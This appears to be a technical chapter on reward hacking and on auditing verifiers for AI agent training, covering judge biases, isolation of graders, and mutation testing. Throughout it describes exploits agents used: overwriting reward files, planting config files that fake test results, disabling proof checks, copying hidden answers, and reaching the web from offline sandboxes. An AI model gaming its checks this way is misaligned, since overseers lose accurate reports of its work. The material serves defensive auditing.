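Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to know which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test bed called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

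reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × [the answer has the favoured feature]

The bracket again equals 1 or 0. The feature was a specific word, a blessing, a particular format, or praise for the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, beginning between steps 68 and 478.

Prime Intellect's secret-word experiments linked how quickly a policy learned a hack to how rare the hack was at the start. Wang and colleagues examined whether the exploited feature was correlated with good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured word was slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting it at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 478. Six runs are too few to confirm the pattern, but it makes sense because training that reinforces good answers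 also reinforces whatever usually accompanies them.

The self-praising model also became worse at following instructions. Its score on a separate test fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, while training without the bias raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, against 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has similar preferences. If so, an auditor who relied on a second judge would have missed the decline.

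A judge may be harder to fool if it uses the product it is grading. The Qwen Team had a judge operate each web page in a live browser. Policies could fool judges that only read the source code by writing more of it, but the browser-based judge was harder to fool this way.

### Checking how the agent got there

A process check examines the steps or reasons behind a result. It can catch an agent that pastes in a published fix, but rules against suspicious steps also flag honest runs. The Qwen Team removed later commits from its workspaces, yet one of its models still searched the project history in 21% of runs. Those runs passed slightly less often than average (56.6% versus 60.0%), so a verifier that failed them all would have discarded many correct fixes that did not depend on the search.

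Grading an agent's reasons is harder because usually nobody can say exactly what the right reasons are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a setting where a program can compute them. In its tasks, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

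The policy explains a decision by citing features. *Precision* is the share of cited features that belong to any of these smallest sets, and *recall* is the largest share of one such set that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the exact reward is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose three features settle a decision, and the policy cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the reward is 0.55. A *sufficiency* verifier, which checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, gives the full reward.

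Arunkumar and colleagues degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and trained against each version for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every run in the background. Before training, they tested the verifiers on pairs of explanations with different true scores. The *selection error* is how often a verifier scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. The policy's true score before training was 0.731.

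| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |

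Under the sufficiency and recall verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier reported a final score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. Under the decision-only verifier, the policy almost always stated the right decision, so its attempts all scored the same and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The remaining two verifiers did no measurable harm. One used an outdated copy of the rules, so it gave many explanations the wrong score but still ranked them in nearly the right order. The other was a language-model judge with a low selection error, though the researchers tested only one judge in one run. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly.

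The size of these effects is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment with different software and settings, the policy still ended below the one trained with exact rewards in all ten runs, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. They could not explain why the gap shrank. They also trained only small models, and few domains are as tidy as access rules. The test of selection error should still be useful elsewhere, since it requires no training and uses only pairs of answers where the auditor knows which is better.

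### Choosing a source and adding a second

A builder should first write down the postcondition and frame condition from the instruction alone. Anyone who reads the reference solution first is likely to mistake its details for requirements. The choice of source then depends on the task:

- For changes to settings, files or records, inspect the final state by using it, and compare everything that should be unchanged with a copy from before the run.
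- For a new program with one right output per input, compare it with a reference implementation on inputs generated after the agent has finished. Check a few of the reference's answers by hand.
- For a new program with many acceptable outputs, check properties, and add some simple cases that have only one answer.
- For a fix to existing code, test through the commands or functions that the issue names. Run the regression tests, and compare the old and new versions on unaffected inputs.
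- For open-ended work, use a judge whose rubric also penalises errors and padding, and leave to ordinary programs whatever they can check.

Process checks belong in the reward when the instruction restricts the method or when copying an answer would defeat the purpose of the task.

Requiring a second verifier to agree reduces false accepts but adds false rejects. Suppose the first verifier accepts 5% of wrong results and rejects 2% of correct ones, while the second accepts 10% and rejects 3%. If their errors are independent, the two together accept only 0.5% of wrong results but reject about 5% of correct ones.

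Adding the second verifier is most valuable on tasks that the policy rarely solves. If 2% of the policy's attempts are correct, 71% of the results that pass the first verifier are wrong, and adding the second verifier cuts this to about 20%. If 60% of attempts are correct, only 3% of the results that pass the first verifier are wrong, and the second verifier removes about as many correct results as wrong ones.

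The calculation also depends on the two verifiers' errors being independent. If half of the wrong results that get past the first verifier are certain to get past the second, the two together accept 2.75% of wrong results instead of 0.5%. Two language-model judges may well share errors like this, since Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges made such similar mistakes. A judge is better paired with a program that inspects the final state than with another judge.

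Developers can leave an expensive or overly strict second source out of the reward and use it to grade only a sample of the passes, much as Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel. A person can then decide, for each disagreement, which of the two sources was wrong.

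## First checks on a new task and separating the verifier from the agent

After a builder decides what a verifier should check, four runs show whether the finished verifier comes close to checking it. None of the runs needs a language model, so they take little compute and an auditor can repeat them across thousands of tasks.

### Four cheap runs

The first check is to run the verifier on the reference solution, which should earn the full reward. If it doesn't, the other results mean little, since a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every hack. The check may fail because the reference solution is wrong, the tests require something outside the task, or the workspace no longer builds after a library change. Rajan dropped one of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because its reference fix did not resolve it.

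Checking tests against the reference fix matters most when a language model wrote them. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. One of them required a function to decode special characters when its purpose was to encode them. Rajan also ran eight tests that a language-model judge had approved, and six failed on the reference fix, so reading the tests was no substitute for running them.

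The reference solution should run in the agent's workspace with the agent's permissions, and its results should reach the verifier the same way an agent's work does. Otherwise a task can pass this check even though no agent could complete it, for example because the reference solution used administrator permissions that the agent doesn't have.

The auditor then submits the untouched workspace, which should earn nothing. If it earns a reward, either the starting workspace already meets the requirement or the verifier passes by default. Partial credit makes these faults easier to miss. If two of five tests pass on the untouched workspace, Shen and colleagues' formula would give a reward of 0.4 for no work, so they require every test to fail there. In tasks mined from GitHub, the pass-to-pass tests succeed on the untouched code by design, so passing them should be required for the reward but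 never add to it.

*Multi-step SWE* by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) is a benchmark of 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent keeps building on its own code. Here, doing nothing means handing in the code from the previous request, so each verifier includes cases that this older code fails.

The next outputs to test are empty and malformed ones, such as a missing file, an empty file or code that doesn't compile. If one of them passes, the verifier probably treats the absence of errors as success. For example, a loop that compares each line of the agent's report with the expected line finds no mismatch in an empty report. The verifiers in Multi-step SWE return zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit.

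Submitting the most common answer every time is also a useful check. One Multi-step SWE task is to write a program that computes the layout of web pages. A single display setting is correct for most page elements, so the verifier credits an element only if all its layout values are right. Submitting a correct solution to a different task is a harder test of the same kind.

Finally, the auditor grades the same submission repeatedly, each time in a fresh copy of the grading machine. The verdict may change because the tests depend on timing, random inputs, the date or an outside website. If a verifier wrongly accepts an untouched workspace one time in 20, ten gradings have a 60% chance of missing the fault. Yet a policy that leaves the workspace untouched in eight attempts at a task has a 34% chance of earning the reward at least once. The auditor needs 59 gradings for a 95% chance of seeing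 the fault, which is practical if the tests take seconds.

### Why a task can pass all four and still be hackable

These runs try one correct solution and several submissions that make no real attempt, so they can miss a reward hack, which resembles neither. For example, SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests guarantee that its tasks pass the first two checks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) still got passing results on almost all of these tasks with a nine-line file. SWE-bench restores known test files before grading but keeps any new file the agent has created. The test runner automatically loads one kind of configuration file, which can overwrite every test result. No reference fix contains such a file, so rerunning the reference fixes would never expose the problem.

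In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported similar weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a task. Rajan puts the total at 45 confirmed exploits and attributes them to poor isolation between processes.

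*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a follow-up by the same group, introduces BenchJack, an auditing tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's grading code and build an exploit that uses only actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine. Because it can read the verifier, these scores overstate how often a policy would cheat.

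Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws from a shared environment were less common than some other kinds, but one was often enough to make the whole benchmark exploitable. In a set of automatically built tasks, the shared grading software is therefore worth checking before any individual test.

Wang, Li and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but when they ran BenchJack again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The patches tended to fail where the agent and the grader shared an environment. An agent that controls the machine can usually find another way to alter the result, so it makes sense to separate the agent from the grader before repairing individual tests.

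### What the agent can reach

Security engineers use the term *trust boundary* for the line between what an untrusted party can change and what the system relies on. In a training environment, the agent is the untrusted party, so the verifier has to be on the side the agent can't change. The table lists the things an agent could influence and the barrier for each.

| Within the agent's reach | Barrier |
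|---|---|
| Test files | Keep them off the agent's machine and load them only for grading |
| Reward file | Write it from an account that submitted code cannot use |
| Libraries and tools that the tests import | Grade in a fresh machine with its own copies, and transfer only the named output files |
| Running processes | End them before computing the reward |
| Timers | Measure with the verifier's own timing program |
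| Stored answers | Remove them from the workspace, and block submitted code from reading them during grading |
| Network | Allow only the connections that the task needs, and test the restriction |

Multi-step SWE applies most of these barriers. Harbor, the software that runs its tasks, waits until the agent stops and then copies the workspace into a separate container with the verifier's own tools and tests. Changes the agent made outside the workspace aren't copied. For instance, the fake Python interpreter that earned full marks on SWE-Bench Pro would have no effect here, because the verifier's container has its own interpreter.

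The builder must also decide how much to copy to the verifier. Zeng and colleagues, who attacked the terminal tasks described earlier, run the reference solution in a disposable workspace and record which files it changes. Those files become the first version of the output specification, and the verifier receives nothing else. This list can be too narrow, as it was in the image-classification task.

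Multi-step SWE copies the whole workspace because any of the code may matter to the next request, though a task can exclude compiled files. Copying more files also lets more tampering through. In a Java modernisation task, a planted class with the same name as the test runner reported every test as passing. The verifier now loads its own test runner first.

Configuration tasks fit this scheme less well because their result is a working machine, not a set of files. In the virtual-display task, a verifier could copy the agent's configuration to a fresh machine with the display driver already installed and start the display there. That would keep the fake tools from affecting the result, but the verifier would no longer check whether the agent had installed the driver.

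### Running code that may be hostile

Copying isn't enough when the output is a program, because the verifier has to run it on the same machine as the tests. Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore treat submitted code as potentially hostile. Their verifiers ignore any compiled program in the workspace and rebuild it from source. They build and run it under an *unprivileged* account, which has no administrator rights and cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs. They end the agent's processes before computing the reward.

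Each of these rules blocks an exploit that worked against an early version. In a task to write tools for the Go programming language, a submitted program read the expected outputs from the verifier's files and passed 62 of 133 cases. In a file-server task, a background process waited for the verifier to write the reward and replaced it with a 1. The fresh container alone would not have prevented this overwrite, since submitted code can start new processes during the tests. The verifier now also passes the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to.

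The attacks came from the benchmark's developers, who tested every new check against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions. These tests are good evidence that the known attacks no longer work, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

### Answers in the workspace and on the internet

Answers can also leak before grading begins, as they did through the git history in SWE-bench. The task reviewers in *BOXBOX* (2026), a system for long-running work on program speed, search the container image for expected outputs, verifier code and construction notes that could reveal the hidden checks. They also check that the agent's files can't replace the verifier's data. Construction notes are a particular risk when tasks are built automatically, because the agent that writes the tests may have worked in the same folders.

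Hiding the tests doesn't help if they are public elsewhere. Multi-step SWE uses some official test suites that anyone can download, so a model may know the expected outputs from its training data. For these tasks, the verifiers add altered versions whose outputs the agent cannot have seen, such as Ethereum tests with different account balances.

An existing program can also serve as a stored answer. In a task to write a compiler for Google's Protocol Buffers data format, one submission contained a compressed copy of the official compiler and unpacked it during the build. The verifier now scans every file the agent can write to, including the contents of compressed files.

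In 56 of the 69 tasks, the only network address the agent can reach is the service that runs the model. The other 13 allow access to the public internet, so an agent could download an existing solution, and a separate verifier can't prevent that.

A setting that turns the internet off may not fully work either. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (2026) reports that publicly available models reached the web from supposedly offline test environments through an unintended capability of common evaluation setups. The researchers had asked models to recover a code word that was no longer in the workspace and expected all of them to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word. The affected evaluation frameworks have since been patched, so an auditor should check which version a project uses. An auditor can run a similar test on any environment meant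 to be offline by putting a random word on a public page, leaving it out of the workspace and checking whether an agent can find it.

### Tasks that reward speed

When the reward depends on running time, the timer is part of the verifier. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* how misleading measured times can be on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs. They used language models to speed up 200 of its tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they considered exploitable. Some programs appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster only because they exploited loopholes.

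Cheating may not explain the whole difference. Some of KernelBench's reference programs are needlessly slow, so an honest solution also beats them easily. Other flaws make the correctness check too weak. If all the correct values are smaller than the verifier's error tolerance, a program that returns only zeros passes. The empty-output check should reveal this.

For small programs, the time the main processor spends preparing the work can also dominate the measurement. Suppose preparation takes 9 microseconds and the calculation takes 1. Doubling the speed of the calculation gives a measured speedup of only 1.05×, while halving the preparation time gives 1.8×. Training on this measurement would mostly reward changes to the preparation. Lange and colleagues responded with robust-kbench, which estimates running time in several ways and varies the inputs and starting values.

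The later Multi-step SWE verifiers build the timing program and the reference library themselves. They also check that the function they time is the one the library calls. On a task for BoringSSL, a cryptography library, one submission still got past these checks by storing its outputs and returning them when an input repeated. This made an encryption function appear to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

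The BOXBOX reviewers found a similar shortcut in a task about a tool that checks Rust code, in which later runs reused a stored result. The task's verifier marks the tool as changed, runs the job twice and requires the build log to show fresh work each time.

Speed tasks in Multi-step SWE use the reward

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct, and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds the one measured earlier for the reference solution. Otherwise each is 0. Taken literally, this puts the reference solution right at the threshold, so random variation in timing could decide whether it passes when graded again. A builder could avoid this by grading the reference solution many times and setting the threshold just below its slowest result.

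The untouched code also needs repeated grading. The speedup is an average over several functions, and the verifier counts any function that seems slower as unchanged. Random variation can therefore only raise the average, possibly past the lowest thresholds, which are just 1.2×.

### When the submission itself fools the check

Isolation protects the verifier's tools and data, but it can't help when the agent submits the kind of file the verifier expects, with contents that mislead the check. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two such runs from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3, both of which earned the full reward from an isolated verifier.

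One task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted component, the kernel, checks proofs. The agent's source file turned off the kernel's check and contained an invalid proof. The verifier rebuilt the project from scratch and accepted the proof. Zheng and colleagues point out that rejecting files with this setting would fix only one symptom. A better fix would be to check the finished proof with a kernel whose settings come only from the verifier.

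The other task was to work out which telecom records refer to the same entity. The agent found the hidden answers in the task's public repository, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. In a different run, an agent built a real matching program and got the same reward. Copying the answers, like pasting a fix from GitHub, leaves no trace in the final file. Blocking the network would have prevented it.

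Zheng and colleagues also examined six standard isolation mechanisms, each on its own. Separating the verifier from the agent removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories of weakness. None of the six helped with verifiers that pass a submission when something goes wrong, or with checks that are too weak for the task. Submitting malformed outputs can expose verifiers that pass on errors, but weak checks need to be strengthened.

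Multi-step SWE has an example of such a repair. One task was to upgrade a Rails web application and remove deprecated functions. The early verifier looked for the warnings that Rails prints when a program uses these functions, and a submission passed by turning the warnings off in its configuration. A fresh container didn't prevent this, because the configuration was a legitimate part of the submission. The verifier now captures the warnings inside the running application, where the configuration can't suppress them. It also checks the Rails version in the running application, because a submission could put any version number in the file that lists it.

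## Mutation testing: planting faults in correct solutions

An auditor can measure how weak a verifier is by giving it wrong solutions and counting how many it accepts. Mutation testing produces many wrong solutions with little effort by planting small faults in a correct one.

### Mutants and the mutation score

A *mutant* is a copy of a correct program with one deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant *survives* if no test kills it.

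A survivor usually means that the tests have a gap. Sometimes, though, the change makes no difference to what the program does. Testers call the result an *equivalent mutant*, and no correct test can kill it. The score therefore leaves equivalent mutants out:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

When mutation testing is applied to a training environment, the reference solution is the program being mutated and the verifier is the test suite being evaluated. The auditor plants faults in the reference solution and checks whether the verifier rejects the resulting mutants. Any mutant that passes is a false accept, unless it behaves the same as the reference solution.

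### A worked example

Suppose the instruction is to write a function that merges the overlapping or touching intervals in a list and returns the result in order, without changing the original list. The reference solution sorts a copy of the list by start, breaking ties by end, and then goes through the intervals one by one. If an interval starts at or before the end of the last interval in the result, the solution extends that last interval to the later of the two ends. Otherwise, it adds the new interval to the result.

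The verifier has three tests:

- Test A gives 1–3, 2–6 and 8–10, and expects 1–6 and 8–10.
- Test B gives 5–7 and 1–2, and expects 1–2 and 5–7.
- Test C gives an empty list and expects an empty list.

The auditor makes ten mutants.

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Doesn't sort | Killed by B |
| Sorts from last to first | Killed by A |
| Combines intervals that are apart and separates those that overlap | Killed by A |
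| Combines every interval with the one before | Killed by A |
| Never combines intervals | Killed by A |
| Extends to the earlier end | Killed by A |
| Crashes on an empty list | Killed by C |
| Combines intervals that overlap but not those that only touch | Survives |
| Always extends to the new interval's end, even if it is earlier | Survives |
| Sorts by start only | Equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent because two intervals with the same start always combine, in either order, into one that takes the later end. The tests kill seven of the other nine mutants, so the mutation score is 7/9, or 78%.

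Each of the two surviving mutants reveals a missing test. One doesn't merge intervals that only touch, so a test that inputs 1–4 and 4–5 and expects 1–5 kills it. The other always takes the new interval's end, so it merges 1–10 and 2–3 into 1–3, and a test that expects 1–10 kills it. With these two tests, the score is 9/9.

Many developers instead measure *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. *MIST-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests, points out that coverage doesn't show whether the tests check the results. Test A alone runs every step of the reference solution, yet it kills only five of the nine mutants.

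### Planting faults in a run

In many agent tasks, the result is a changed database or machine, and there is no program to mutate. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, therefore planted faults in the run itself, by editing the list of commands or clicks that completes the task. The procedure has six steps:

1. Replay the reference solution and confirm that the verifier accepts it. Drop the task if it doesn't.
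2. Choose the fault types and write them down before grading anything. They should include missing work, wrong values and changes that nobody requested.
3. Apply one fault to the correct run and replay it from a clean start.
4. Inspect the result with separate queries to confirm that it is wrong.
5. Grade it with the unmodified verifier.
6. Count a pass as a false accept only if step 4 confirmed the error. Record harmless edits, unconfirmed passes and failed replays separately.

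Step 4 is necessary because an edit can leave the result correct, as with an equivalent mutant. In nine WorkArena runs, Abrich left out a field that the task asked for, and the verifier still passed the run. The verifier was right because the requested value was the form's default.

The auditor's own software can also produce false results. In an earlier version of the audit, the program that filled in the forms shared its settings with the verifier. In nine runs, it replaced the serial number the verifier expected with its own, so records with the wrong number passed. Abrich had counted these runs as confirmed false accepts but withdrew them after finding the fault by reading the code. Later runs checked that the verifier's expected values did not change during the run.

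Mutation testing requires a workspace that resets cleanly, actions that a script can replay and a verifier that gives the same verdict each time. A language-model judge may not be that consistent, so auditors need to treat it separately.

### Repeated payments in AppWorld

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, and its verifiers are tests on the apps' databases. Abrich audited 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. To simulate missing or wrong work, Abrich edited correct solutions so that each one claimed success without doing anything, dropped the last change, made only the first of several similar changes, or altered one value. The verifiers rejected all 168 of these runs.

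Another edit repeated the last change. The verifiers accepted 39 of the 48 runs with this edit, a detection rate of 19% across all runs. In 33 of those 39, the repetition added no further database change. Following an artist twice, for instance, probably has the same effect as following them once. Abrich classes these 33 passes as unconfirmed, because the check counted changes without comparing values. The repetition did add a change in the other 15 runs, and the verifiers rejected nine of them, so the detection rate for confirmed duplicates is 60%.

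The six false accepts come from two templates. In one, the agent must send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. In the example Abrich describes, the correct run sends three requests, and the edited run sends a fourth that duplicates one of them. The tests match new requests to the expected amounts by recipient, which merges the duplicate with the original, and no test counts the requests. In the other template, the edited run adds the same song to a queue twice. The tests compare the songs as a set, which ignores repeats.

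Abrich repaired each template by adding one assertion. The first requires exactly one new request per coworker who owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs on these templates that the original tests had passed. One of those 13 had started playing music without being asked. The original tests miss this change, and so do the repaired ones, because the added assertions check only the number of new requests or songs.

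These gaps matter for training because three published reinforcement-learning methods train on a set of tasks that includes the payment template and compute their rewards from these tests. A run that sent a duplicate payment request would get the same full reward as a correct run. Abrich didn't train a model, so it's unknown whether a policy would learn to send duplicates. The reward doesn't favour duplicates over correct runs, but it wouldn't correct a policy that started sending them by retrying uncertain requests.

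Agents do make this mistake. In 29 of 249 runs published with AppWorld where an agent created a payment request, the agent repeated the call with identical contents. All 29 runs failed, nine of them partly because a test required exactly one new request. Some AppWorld tasks therefore already have the check that the two faulty templates lack.

### Extra form fields in WorkArena

WorkArena tests agents on ServiceNow, a web application that companies use to manage requests and equipment. Its form verifier has a check for the frame condition, the requirement that nothing else changes. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent edits a field outside the task, and the verifier gives no reward if it finds the flag.

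Abrich compared correct runs on a form with runs that filled in one extra field. When the verifier ran once, after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs with the extra field, even though a separate query confirmed each time that the database had saved the extra value. The flag was missing in all 36, apparently because submitting the form loads a new page and the flag existed only on the old one.

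These 36 runs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form. Abrich had scheduled 84 comparisons, but 48 were unusable. In 27, each copy of the task generated its own serial number, so the two runs weren't comparable. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden, disabled or read-only.

BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls the verifier after every step. If an agent fills in the fields and submits the form in a single step, the verifier runs only after submission, but it also runs earlier if the agent acts more gradually. Abrich therefore tested the same 12 fields with a check after each entry.

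| Extra field | When the run filled it in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | All 12 rejected |
| Drop-down menu | Last | All 4 rejected |
| Text, or link to another record | Last | All 8 accepted |

The likely cause is that a text field registers a change only when the user moves to something else, while a drop-down menu registers it as soon as the user picks an option. If the text field comes last, the agent's next click is on the submit button, and the new page removes the flag before the verifier can read it. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

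### The wrong-task test

An auditor can also submit a correct run from a different task instead of planting a fault. This is most informative when the two tasks differ in one detail, such as the amount or recipient of a payment. A verifier that accepts the run probably checks that a payment happened without checking which one.

Abrich tried 118 such near-identical pairs, 43 in AppWorld and 75 in WorkArena, and the verifiers rejected all of them. They also rejected 2,571 pairs of less similar tasks, but this is weaker evidence because any one of a verifier's checks could reject a run for an unrelated task. The near-identical pairs don't include the payment template, so they provide no evidence about its tests.

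### How far these results reach

Abrich's figures don't estimate how often either benchmark accepts wrong results. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the verifiers' code, so they target places that already looked weak. Variants of the same template also almost always got the same verdict, so three false accepts from one template are closer to one observation than to three. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change was repeating the last call, so other side effects remain untested.

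Still, every confirmed false accept was an unrequested change. Abrich cites a similar result from a preprint by Sun (2026), who edited saved end states from three agent benchmarks and resubmitted them to the official verifiers. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and the ten they accepted were all changes outside the task.

### Mutating GPU programs by the thousand

Writing edits by hand works for a few templates, but simple rules can produce thousands of mutants of a program. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) took this rule-based approach with KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs. KernelBench's official check runs each submission on five sets of random inputs and accepts small numerical differences from the reference.

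The researchers had a language model write a correct program for each of 188 problems and checked each one against the official reference. Applying about 120 mutation rules to these programs produced 10,303 mutants. The researchers removed those that didn't compile, duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original program, which left 8,253.

Du and colleagues dealt with any equivalent mutants still in the set by requiring a *witness* for each mutant, an input on which the correct program passes and the mutant fails. They found one for 7,384 mutants, and the official check missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. The other 869 may be equivalent, or they may be faults that the inputs tried couldn't expose. Counting all of them as misses raises the rate to 25.7%, so the true rate for these mutants is between the two.

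The average hides large differences between fault types:

| Fault type | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds instead of subtracting | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reads rows as columns | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Breaks a tie the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skips the last few elements | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Doesn't wait for parallel work to finish | 27.8% |
| Precision | Stores results with too few digits | 78.6% |

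Some of these gaps would remain even with more random inputs of the same kind. The official inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a program that should first replace negative numbers with zero can skip that step and still pass every time. Boundary faults often go undetected because the official array sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs.

Choosing inputs for the faults they reveal works much better. With two chosen inputs per problem, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the witnessed mutants, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. When they chose the inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half, they detected 94.8%, a fairer estimate of the detection rate for new faults of the same kinds.

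Harsher inputs can also cause false rejects. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals, and extreme inputs can push this difference past the tolerance. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that generates inputs across a huge range of sizes, and it rejected correct programs 107 times. Every new test input should therefore go through the reference solution, and preferably a second correct solution, before it counts against a submission.

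Mutation scores can also show how much each part of a repair helps. KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark, added four kinds of hidden input and a tighter tolerance. The tolerance raised detection of planted faults by 4.5 percentage points and the inputs raised it by 4.0, for a total of 8.5. All four kinds of input rescale the same numbers without changing the array sizes, so adding more inputs of these kinds would not expose faults in the code that handles leftover elements.

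### Using mutants to screen generated tasks

Builders can apply the same test to every new task before releasing it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates office-style tasks spanning several applications. Many of its early verifiers checked only that a run's results were consistent with each other. Such a verifier might confirm that an invoice total equals the sum of its lines even if every line is wrong. The pipeline therefore ties each verifier to the reference results and then plants faults in the run.

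In one batch, the pipeline replayed 17,857 faulty runs across 417 candidate tasks, and 327 tasks met the required detection rate. The verifiers caught 31% of the faults. Another 36% showed up only in a comparison with the reference outcome, though the pipeline counts these as detected too. The remaining 33% went unnoticed. An auditor assessing the verifiers should count a fault as detected only if it would change the reward.

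*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports a comparable figure for tasks mined from software repositories, where the benchmark's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests killed 77.1% of 1,962 mutants across 271 tasks. A mutant counted as killed only if it failed a test that the unmutated code had passed. Otherwise, tests that were already broken would have inflated the score. Some of the surviving 22.9% may be equivalent mutants, so that figure is an upper limit on the faults the tests missed in this set.

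### Testing for false rejects as well

A verifier that rejects everything kills every mutant, so the audit also needs edits that the verifier should accept because they keep the result correct.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent acts as an assistant on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of reference actions. To test the verifier, the researchers altered the reference actions in ways they knew would keep a run correct or make it wrong, then checked whether its verdicts were correct. For example, the verifier should accept an email that has been reworded without changing its meaning, but reject one sent to the wrong person.

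The Gaia2 verifier first checks that the agent used each of these tools exactly as often as the reference solution did. This would catch AppWorld's duplicate payment requests, but the verifier also rejects an agent that sends a message through a different app than the reference solution did, even if the instruction arguably allows either.

Froger and colleagues acknowledge that their edits "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what agents do, so they also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 real agent runs. The verifier matched the labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model that judged whole runs by itself matched the labels on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

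Even so, a policy trained against an early version of the verifier learned to fool it in tasks that required a single written answer. The policy filled its messages with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model inside the verifier to accept answers with no meaningful content. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

### What a high score leaves out

A high mutation score is decent evidence that a verifier catches ordinary mistakes. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing tests that detect mutants and other failed patches. On a separate set of repairs, which included wrong patches that models had written naturally, its tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong patches, up from 73.0% before this training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only whether the patch was correct gave about a third of that gain. The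 study used the benchmark's own tests to decide which patches were wrong, so the result doesn't cover mistakes that those tests miss.

A perfect score still leaves uncertainty about how many other mutants would survive. Mohsin and colleagues give the general form of the earlier calculation for 300 rejected solutions. If a fixed set of tests kills all M mutants in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of such mutants that would survive is 1 − 0.05^(1/M). The limit is 28% for nine mutants and 3% for 100. The 28% limit doesn't apply to the 9/9 score in the interval example, because two of the tests were written to kill specific mutants, so the auditor would need a fresh sample.

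Even a fresh sample of mutants wouldn't represent the attempts of an agent searching for reward, because those attempts come from a different source. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, offers a formal guarantee that tests with a high mutation score will detect real faults. The guarantee assumes the coupling effect, which doesn't reliably hold for an agent searching for reward. For example, a program that recognises the five inputs in the interval tests and returns stored answers gets full marks but can't merge any other list.

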